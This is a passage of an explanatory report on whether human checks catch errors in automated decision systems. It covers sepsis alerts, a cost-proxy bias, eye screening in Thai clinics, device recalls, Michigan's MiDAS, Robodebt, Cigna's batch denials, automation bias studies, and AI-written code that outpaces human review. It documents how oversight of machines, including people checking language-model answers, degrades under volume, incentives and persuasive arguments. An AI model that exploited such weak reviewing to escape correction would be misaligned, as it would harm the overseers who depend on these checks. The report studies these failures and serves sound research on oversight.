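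The two methods suit different purposes. A hospital deciding which patients to watch may care whether the model flags someone at any point in their stay, while a nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether it is right at that moment. The Tufts figures may also be unusually low, because the hospitals used the model without local retraining. A similar calculation with a 12-hour window gave 0.75 to 0.85 in the four health systems.

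The studies conflict on how to reduce excessive alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alerts, and that the silence then suppresses the correctly timed ones. The silencing rule is part of the system staff use, but a test of the model's scores alone would not reveal its effect.

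The evaluation in four health systems was not designed to measure whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original, four years after the Michigan study provided evidence of a fault in it.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The algorithm that predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for need helped American health systems choose patients for expensive programmes of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to this widely used commercial product's inputs and predictions, and to data on patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

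The algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, which supports calling what followed a failure of design intent. The annual averages in the hospital's records show why predicting cost defeated that goal:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Actual cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Risk score, as a percentile | 50 | 52 |

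Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which means health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

Suppose a hospital spends $3,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $2,400 on Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $12,000 a year. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give them the same score, even though the Black patient is sicker.

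The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers found this gap by comparing the scores with the number of chronic conditions instead of with cost.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if the hospital closed this gap. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the disparity was, but it does not predict the effect of training the algorithm on a different target, because a new algorithm would make its own errors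 and might not produce equally ill groups at the threshold.

The researchers tried a new prediction target with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. They combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. Either figure would be a large improvement from changing only what the algorithm predicts, but neither article establishes how many hospitals adopted the change.

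The national data are better evidence about the product as a whole than a study of one hospital could be, but they cover only one product. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year, and the researchers considered the algorithm typical. Other tools that predict cost might have the same fault, but each would need its own test.

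### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so clinics regularly photograph patients' eyes. In Thailand, nurses sent the photographs to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. Google developed a model to read the photographs on the spot. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, Google aimed to give results in ten minutes instead of up to ten weeks, and the model was 90% accurate in the laboratory.

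Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Most of the team worked for Google, which developed the system, but the study reported problems openly. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) called it the first study of how a deep-learning tool works in real clinical settings.

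Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject photographs that were not good enough. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the photograph showed no disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images.

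The system also had to upload every image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

The underlying cause was a shift in the inputs. Rejecting unclear images was a sensible precaution, because guessing could have led the system to report damaged eyes as healthy. The rejections exposed a failure that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but they burdened nurses and patients. Accuracy on the accepted photographs doesn't reflect that burden.

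The nurses did not oppose the tool. Before using it, some hoped it would teach them to read the images better. Most felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how severely. Others wanted its results to back up their judgement, which doctors tended to dismiss. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues. Interviews and observation at eleven clinics can show how a system disrupts people's work, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

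The tool did better in a later trial. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested it on patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The tool detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists reading the same images. It correctly cleared 95.4% of the other patients, compared with 95.5% for the specialists. The trial excluded patients if staff could not photograph their eyes, so these figures measure how well the tool reads images, not how many patients it can serve.

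### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recall records cover every device a regulator has authorised, including those no researcher has studied. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) counted 903 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Their makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 1.2 years after approval.

Both figures are likely to rise as the devices get older. A device approved a year before the count could be included only if it was recalled within that year, which biases the median delay downwards.

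A recall can concern a fault unrelated to the model's predictions, so it doesn't always mean that the model failed. Recalls often lead to repairs, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that companies had formally withdrawn few AI devices from the market.

Inadequate testing before approval may contribute to recalls. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study of how well they worked on patients, though that number means little without a comparison with devices that were not recalled. The 2026 study modeled the risk of recall across devices and found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk. Its explanation is that tests on too few patients, or on unrepresentative ones, can hide how a device will behave elsewhere. A company that skips clinical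 studies may also be careless in other ways, so requiring a study might not prevent as many recalls as the association suggests.

Like post-mortems, recall counts omit faults that nobody reports, such as a missed illness that a doctor later diagnoses without the model's help.

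## What reviews found where organisations removed human checks

How many of a system's errors reach people depends on how often it is wrong and on the checks that follow it. Official reviews have examined two benefit programmes, in Michigan and Australia, that took staff out of decisions. Both followed rules that people had written and used no machine learning.

### How checks combine

A simple formula gives the number of errors that survive a series of checks:

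errors that escape = errors made × share the first check misses × share the next check misses

Suppose the benefits office decides 100,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of these 5,000 errors, which leaves 2,000. Appeals catch 10% of those, so 1,800 remain. If the office removes the reviewer, all 5,000 errors reach appeals and 4,500 remain afterwards. To do as well without the reviewer, the office would have to cut its original error rate from 5% to 2%.

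Each share in the formula is a share of the errors that reach that check. If two reviewers look for the same things, the second may catch nothing, because the first has already removed every error that either could find. A reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the software will also miss the errors that rule causes. Suppose half of the 5,000 errors come from bad records and half from an office manual that misstates the law. A reviewer who follows the manual catches 60% of the record errors and none of the others, so 3,500 errors go on to appeal. Hiring more reviewers who follow the same manual would not catch the 2,500 errors it causes.

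The formula leaves out reviewers' own mistakes. A reviewer who corrects 3,000 errors but also overturns 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions adds 950 new errors.

A caseworker is therefore most useful when she does something the software doesn't. She can phone a claimant to ask why two records disagree, request payslips from an employer, or read a letter already on file. She may notice a pattern after the tenth strange case from one housing estate and tell her manager. She can also refuse to sign a decision she thinks is unlawful. Software that compares two databases does none of this unless someone has designed it to.

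### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the state adopted it under financial pressure. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The state wanted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. People it wrongly accused lost their benefits, and some also lost their homes or part of their wages.

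The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, from which the last column follows:

| Original decision | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
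| By the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The lower reversal rate suggests that investigators helped, but the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer. If it referred the cases with the most evidence of fraud, fewer of them would have been wrong even if the investigators had done nothing.

The table also omits accusations that investigators dropped, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty. Suppose both groups had started with 850 wrong accusations in every 1,000. To bring the reversal rate down to 44%, investigators would have had to drop about 730 of the 850 wrong accusations (86%) and none of the 150 correct ones. Staff who also approved thousands of findings based on a faulty rule seem unlikely to have caught that many errors, so the two groups probably differed from the start.

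In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had treated these overpayments as fraud. The 85% therefore measures how often the agency withdrew an accusation of fraud, and the share of people who had been paid correctly was lower.

Many accounts say instead that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Public's *State review* traces this figure to an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 cases the program flagged. In 2016, the agency reviewed more than 20,000 findings made by the program alone, before it turned to those that involved staff. If the 93% describes 20,000 of these, the agency must have reversed about 77% of the program's remaining findings to reach 85% overall. Carr gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system, but the final review does not support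 that.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), by May 2017 reviewers had examined 14,454 fraud determinations made with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of these reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would seem to have been earning in March too.

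Using averaging in this way was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so involving staff did not remove it. If reviewers had upheld all the findings based on averaging, they would have reversed only 13% of the cases. Most of the errors staff missed therefore came from a rule that both they and the program applied.

Other mistakes were the kind a caseworker can correct. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it had received relevant information after the original decision but had not considered it. A phone call or another look at the file could have helped the roughly 1,500 people in these two groups.

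The reviewers' decisions are also an imperfect standard. Reviewers reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often failed to supply one. Some claimants whose findings were reversed may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency no longer had enough evidence to say so.

The agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015, after about 22 months. It told Michigan Public that trained staff now decide every case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The state also had a financial interest in fraud findings, though this doesn't prove that money delayed the correction. Michigan Public reports that the fund for penalties and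 interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to balance the budget.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an attempt to recover welfare overpayments by comparing what recipients declared with what their employers told the tax office. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. The commission's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

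The Department of Human Services had compared these records for years, but it had treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Commission identified five changes under Robodebt:

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Income figure from the tax office | A reason to open the file | Enough to raise a debt without confirmation |
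| Finding the evidence | The officer's job | The recipient's job |
| Averaging income | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the department had accepted no other information |
| Staff | Officers handled each case | Recipients dealt with a website in most cases |
| Period | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. It had planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years. At their earlier pace, its officers would have taken about 43 years to complete them.

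The remaining cases were also less likely to involve a debt than the ones officers used to choose. The Commission thought that earlier reviews had probably found most of the overpaid money from those years. The department assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts, ignoring the probable fall in the share of cases that involved one.

### How averaging created debts

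Australian law based each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight. Robodebt averaged the income an employer had reported over the period the employer had given, and treated that average as the person's income in every fortnight. The period was often the whole financial year, even if the person had worked for only part of it.

In a simplified example with invented rates, a woman works for ten fortnights at $2,600 each, then is unemployed for sixteen and receives the full benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight.

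| | Ten fortnights at work | Sixteen fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,600 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | Not relevant | $75 |

Her averaged income is $850 above the limit, which reduces her benefit by $425. Over sixteen fortnights this produces a debt of $6,800, and Robodebt's 10% penalty would bring it to $7,480. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only if she earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period her employer reported.

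Recipients could prevent this by proving what they had earned, but the department made it difficult. It wrote to former recipients at addresses it had held for years. Its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the reviews went back five years. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters to make people respond online. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed the annual total, but the department didn't warn them that it would average it.

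A 2015 pilot had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's conclusion that, at full scale, about 60% of reviews could therefore be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The actual result was worse than that, as by 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

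The staff who remained had less power to correct mistakes. In January 2017, an employee told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The department said in a media statement that the employee's claims were incorrect. The Commission called this response specious, because the department had recognised it needed to introduce a manual check.

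### What automation does not explain

Robodebt's faults came to light quickly. Within four months of the full launch, newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide, and the national body for welfare charities had written to the minister about averaging and the difficulty of getting old payslips. The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. The government went on using averaging alone to raise debts until November 2019, so most of the delay in stopping the wrong decisions came after the faults had been detected.

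Most of the harm may date from this later period. The *Government Response* (2023) from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists 220,439 reviews under the scheme before 2017, 681,292 in a programme that began in early 2017 and 247,459 in another that began in October 2018. About 81% of the reviews therefore came after the problems were apparent. The government that issued the response was formed by the former ministers' political opponents and had reason to stress this, but the counts come from an exhibit in the inquiry.

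The Commission describes a series of legal warnings, most of which had little effect:

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the scheme needed no new legislation |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, questioned the scheme's legality | They supplied new in-house advice that cited no law, and later a false explanation of why it differed from the 2014 advice |
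| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | They neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for one woman's debt | They chose to reduce her debt to nil to try to end her court case, and sought advice from the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government settled a second court case and stopped relying on averaging alone |

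The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers used his report to defend the scheme. His external review ended up protecting the error because the officials he was investigating controlled much of the information he saw.

Officials concealed the need for new legislation, and ministers wanted savings and attacked critics in the media. Replacing caseworkers with software caused none of this. In its response, the government said that the former ministers bear ultimate responsibility, but accepted that the public service also failed. The Royal Commission referred several people to other bodies for investigation. According to On Line Opinion's *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found two of the people referred to it corrupt, and no prosecution followed.

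Having people in the process would not have been enough alone. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme in which officers handled the cases, but they still raised debts from the tax figures when recipients did not respond. When the website later failed, the department brought in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. They could help individuals, but the department kept using averaging, the rule that caused the errors.

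Even so, IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Automation made it practical to pursue hundreds of thousands of people whose cases officers would never have had time to review. It also removed the officer who would have phoned the woman in the example, or asked her employer when she had worked. The rule was also faulty when staff applied it, but the old process required them to look for better evidence first.

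The scheme also cost the government far more than it saved. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. Instead, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

### A doctor's signature at Cigna

An organisation can formally keep a human check while removing most of what the person does. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes the PxDx process at Cigna, a large American health insurer. An algorithm compares each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considers acceptable for it. If they don't match, a company doctor signs the denial, often in a batch. According to former employees, the doctors did not see patient records or use their medical judgement.

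Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal documents obtained by Rucker and colleagues show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims on these grounds over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

The doctor is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the signature has almost no value under the formula. A doctor who hasn't opened the file can't discover that a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis code or that the patient had an unusual reason for the test. Removing the doctor would probably have changed few decisions.

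Cigna called the reporting by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the process to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the process allows automatic approval of claims with the correct codes. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

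A doctor may have little to add if the only question is whether two codes match, but that is a reason to automate the decision openly, not to present it as a medical review. It is also unclear whether the process departed from Cigna's intent, which may have been to reject claims cheaply rather than to have doctors exercise judgement. A former official who helped to conceive the process told ProPublica that his team had worried about a "legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

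The courts have not decided whether the process was lawful. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, though the patients may amend them. The judge also agreed with Cigna that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

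A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another patient from the case, leaving two who hope to represent a larger class. In a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the parties said that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they would coordinate questioning its witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. The published figures show only how little time the doctors spent on the denials, but these documents may eventually show how many of the denials were wrong.

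### Why appeals catch so few errors

When an organisation removes its reviewers, it often points to the right to appeal as the remaining safeguard. The Michigan figures give a rough estimate of how many errors appeals catch. People had resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals and left 62,784 findings unchallenged. The agency later reversed about 44,100 of the unchallenged findings. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have caught only about 10% of the findings eventually overturned.

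The true share was probably smaller, because some appeals must have failed. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds. At that rate, about 2,000 of the fraud appeals would have succeeded, or about 4% of the total. Comparing appeals with the later review is a little unfair to appeals, because the review reversed many findings based on a federal ruling on averaging that judges may not have had at the time.

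An organisation that treats a lack of appeals as a sign of accuracy can therefore be badly wrong. When Michigan's agency reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, it overturned about 70% of them. People may not appeal because they don't understand the decision, no longer have their records or don't have time. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, so recipients had little to argue against. Former Cigna employees told Rucker and colleagues that the company knew many patients would pay a bill rather than appeal.

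The patients suing Cigna allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Cigna denies running any illegal scheme, and no court has tested the figure. If the figure is right and 5% of denials are wrong, appeals could correct at most 4% of the wrong denials, and only if every appeal challenged a wrong denial and succeeded.

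Appeals can protect many more people if the organisation treats a successful one as evidence about its rule. One ruling that averaging can't prove a debt would then protect everyone whose debt was based on averaging. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal made several such rulings about Robodebt. The Department of Human Services should have referred them to the Department of Social Services, which could have appealed if it disagreed. Instead, Human Services corrected the individual debts and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

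The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify rulings with wider significance, tell senior staff about them and publish important decisions on social security. It also asked the government to consider a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, and a body that could audit them. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

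Australia has been slow to regulate automated decisions. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, the government finished consulting the public in January 2025 but has not said when it will publish draft rules. An independent member of parliament introduced her own bill in September 2026, and the House of Representatives is still considering it. The report also covers a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, says that the tool often underestimates people's needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct the result.

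An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) similarly complains that when someone appeals an automated decision, a reviewer in the department or at the tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, an appeal could correct a mistake in the information the assessor entered, but not errors caused by the system's rules.

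## Whether people who check a machine's output catch its errors

Cigna's doctors could hardly have found an error in 1.2 seconds, but reviewers with enough time and authority can miss errors too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using the example of operators in automated industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

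Operators rarely have to take over from an automated system, and when they do, it tends to be in unusual conditions that demand the most skill. But operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose that skill through lack of practice. Even motivated people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will have difficulty judging those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

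The benefits office could run into the same problem. If the model clears all the ordinary claims, a new caseworker sees only flagged ones and never learns how untidy an honest claim can look. Bainbridge argued from what psychologists knew about skill and attention, so measuring the size of these effects was left to later experiments.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

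Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, when other information points the other way. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Students watched a set of instruments, some with an automated aid that reported events and recommended actions. Students with the aid made errors of omission when it failed to report an event, responding correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. They made errors of commission when the aid recommended something wrong, following it about 65% of the time although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

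A caseworker who reads only flagged claims can prevent errors of commission by refusing to suspend an honest claimant, but not errors of omission, because she never sees the frauds the model did not flag.

Professionals also follow wrong advice, not just students in a simulator, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong.

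| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

The groups were small. Correct suggestions may also have raised the figures in the first column, in which case the difference between the columns overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. But experience made almost no difference when the advice was right and a large difference when the advice was wrong. If automation deprives junior radiologists of practice, their lack of experience may not show until the machine makes a mistake.

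A machine's advice can also affect how people treat different groups. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at assessing both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. The score tended to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. An audit of the score would not have revealed this disparity, which arose from how people used the score. The participants were not judges, who have training and may respond differently.

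### Whether a person and a machine do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination lost most in tasks that required a decision and tended to gain when people were creating something. Adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better than the people, but the combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

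The loss may be smaller with newer systems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a checker's value. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a caseworker corrects 40 of those errors but overturns 60 correct decisions. Together they make 120 errors, so the caseworker reduces accuracy. But if the 40 corrections restored payments to honest people and the 60 mistakes let fraudulent claims through, the office might still prefer to keep her.

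A language model's answer is harder to check than a fraud score in one respect, because the model can also generate arguments for it. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people recruited online answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on about 75% of them. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. All of them could question it, and half first read arguments it had generated for both possible answers. Reading both sets of arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

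In a second study, participants checked longer answers by searching the web, and some also got guidance from the model on how to check. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. Time and access to other sources are therefore not enough to make someone an effective checker.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people who talked to a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, suggest that this could happen without people detecting any errors in the model's reasoning, if they answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. For example, if a person knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 75% of the others right, the pair scores 80%. On the factual questions, participants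 who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This might be because long conversations were unhelpful, or because people talked longer about harder questions.

People who check a model's output have an advantage when they know things the model doesn't, but that advantage will shrink as models improve. It may last longer in the benefits office, where a caseworker can learn things from a phone call that aren't in any database.

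A 2025 review counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, with weaker effects when experts did realistic tasks. The count doesn't measure how large the bias is, and a small study may miss a real effect. But the findings are a reason not to apply the figures for students or online workers directly to experienced staff.

### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence that automation erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that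 can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

This fits Bainbridge's account, since doctors who were used to the prompts may have searched less carefully without them. But the centres also did 734 examinations with the software after its introduction, which brought the total to 1,382, up from 795 in the earlier period, and busier doctors may find less. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with the software and 22.4% of those without it, and both rates were below the rate before anyone used it. Something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, probably contributed, unless the software made doctors worse even while it was helping them.

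Three months is also a short time for doctors with long experience to lose a skill. A change in habit is more plausible, and it might be easier to reverse. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to work without the software for a year and then testing all of them without it. The study does not cover people who learn with the software from the start, among whom the loss of skill should be greatest if Bainbridge's argument is right.

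### Conditions that make checking more or less effective

When errors are rare, checking brings little reward. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to check a flagged claim properly and finds 60% of the errors, and each error she misses creates ten hours of work for her office later. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, a check saves the office 18 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If the vendor improves the model and the error rate falls to 2%, a check saves only about seven minutes, less than it takes, so a manager who counts only staff time would tell her to stop checking.

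If the checker does stop checking, 2% of the decisions will still be wrong, the same share as with a worse model and a careful checker. The better model has reduced the office's work without making claimants any safer. The office's calculation also leaves out the harm an error does to a claimant, who might lose her home.

Incentives can change how carefully people check. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In many jobs, the incentives instead favor agreeing with the machine. A caseworker who wrongly overrules the model has to explain herself, while one who wrongly agrees with it can blame the software. A daily target for closing files adds to the pressure to agree.

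According to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Recchia and colleagues cite, heavy workload makes automation bias worse, but the bias also occurs when people have only one task. Giving the benefits office more caseworkers should therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Whether people catch errors also depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. A checker can tell in a minute from a claimant's payslip whether the model got her income right. But if the only way to check a risk assessment is to redo it from scratch, the checker has to do that or accept the machine's answer. A checker who sees the machine's answer first may also find reasons to agree with it. The office could ask for the checker's judgement before showing the score, but then the machine would save the checker no time.

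### When AI writes code faster than people can review it

Software companies keep detailed records of who checked what. A programmer who wants to change a shared program normally submits the change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

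Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

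Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person who wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore left comments in more reviews overall than before. But the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, and the typical reviewer handled the extra load mainly by approving more changes without comment.

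The problem was the number of changes; reviewers did not seem to pay less attention to a change because AI had written it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI work were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the target was set, they also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

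Evidence from public software projects is similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 332 active projects and found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap was no longer consistent when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

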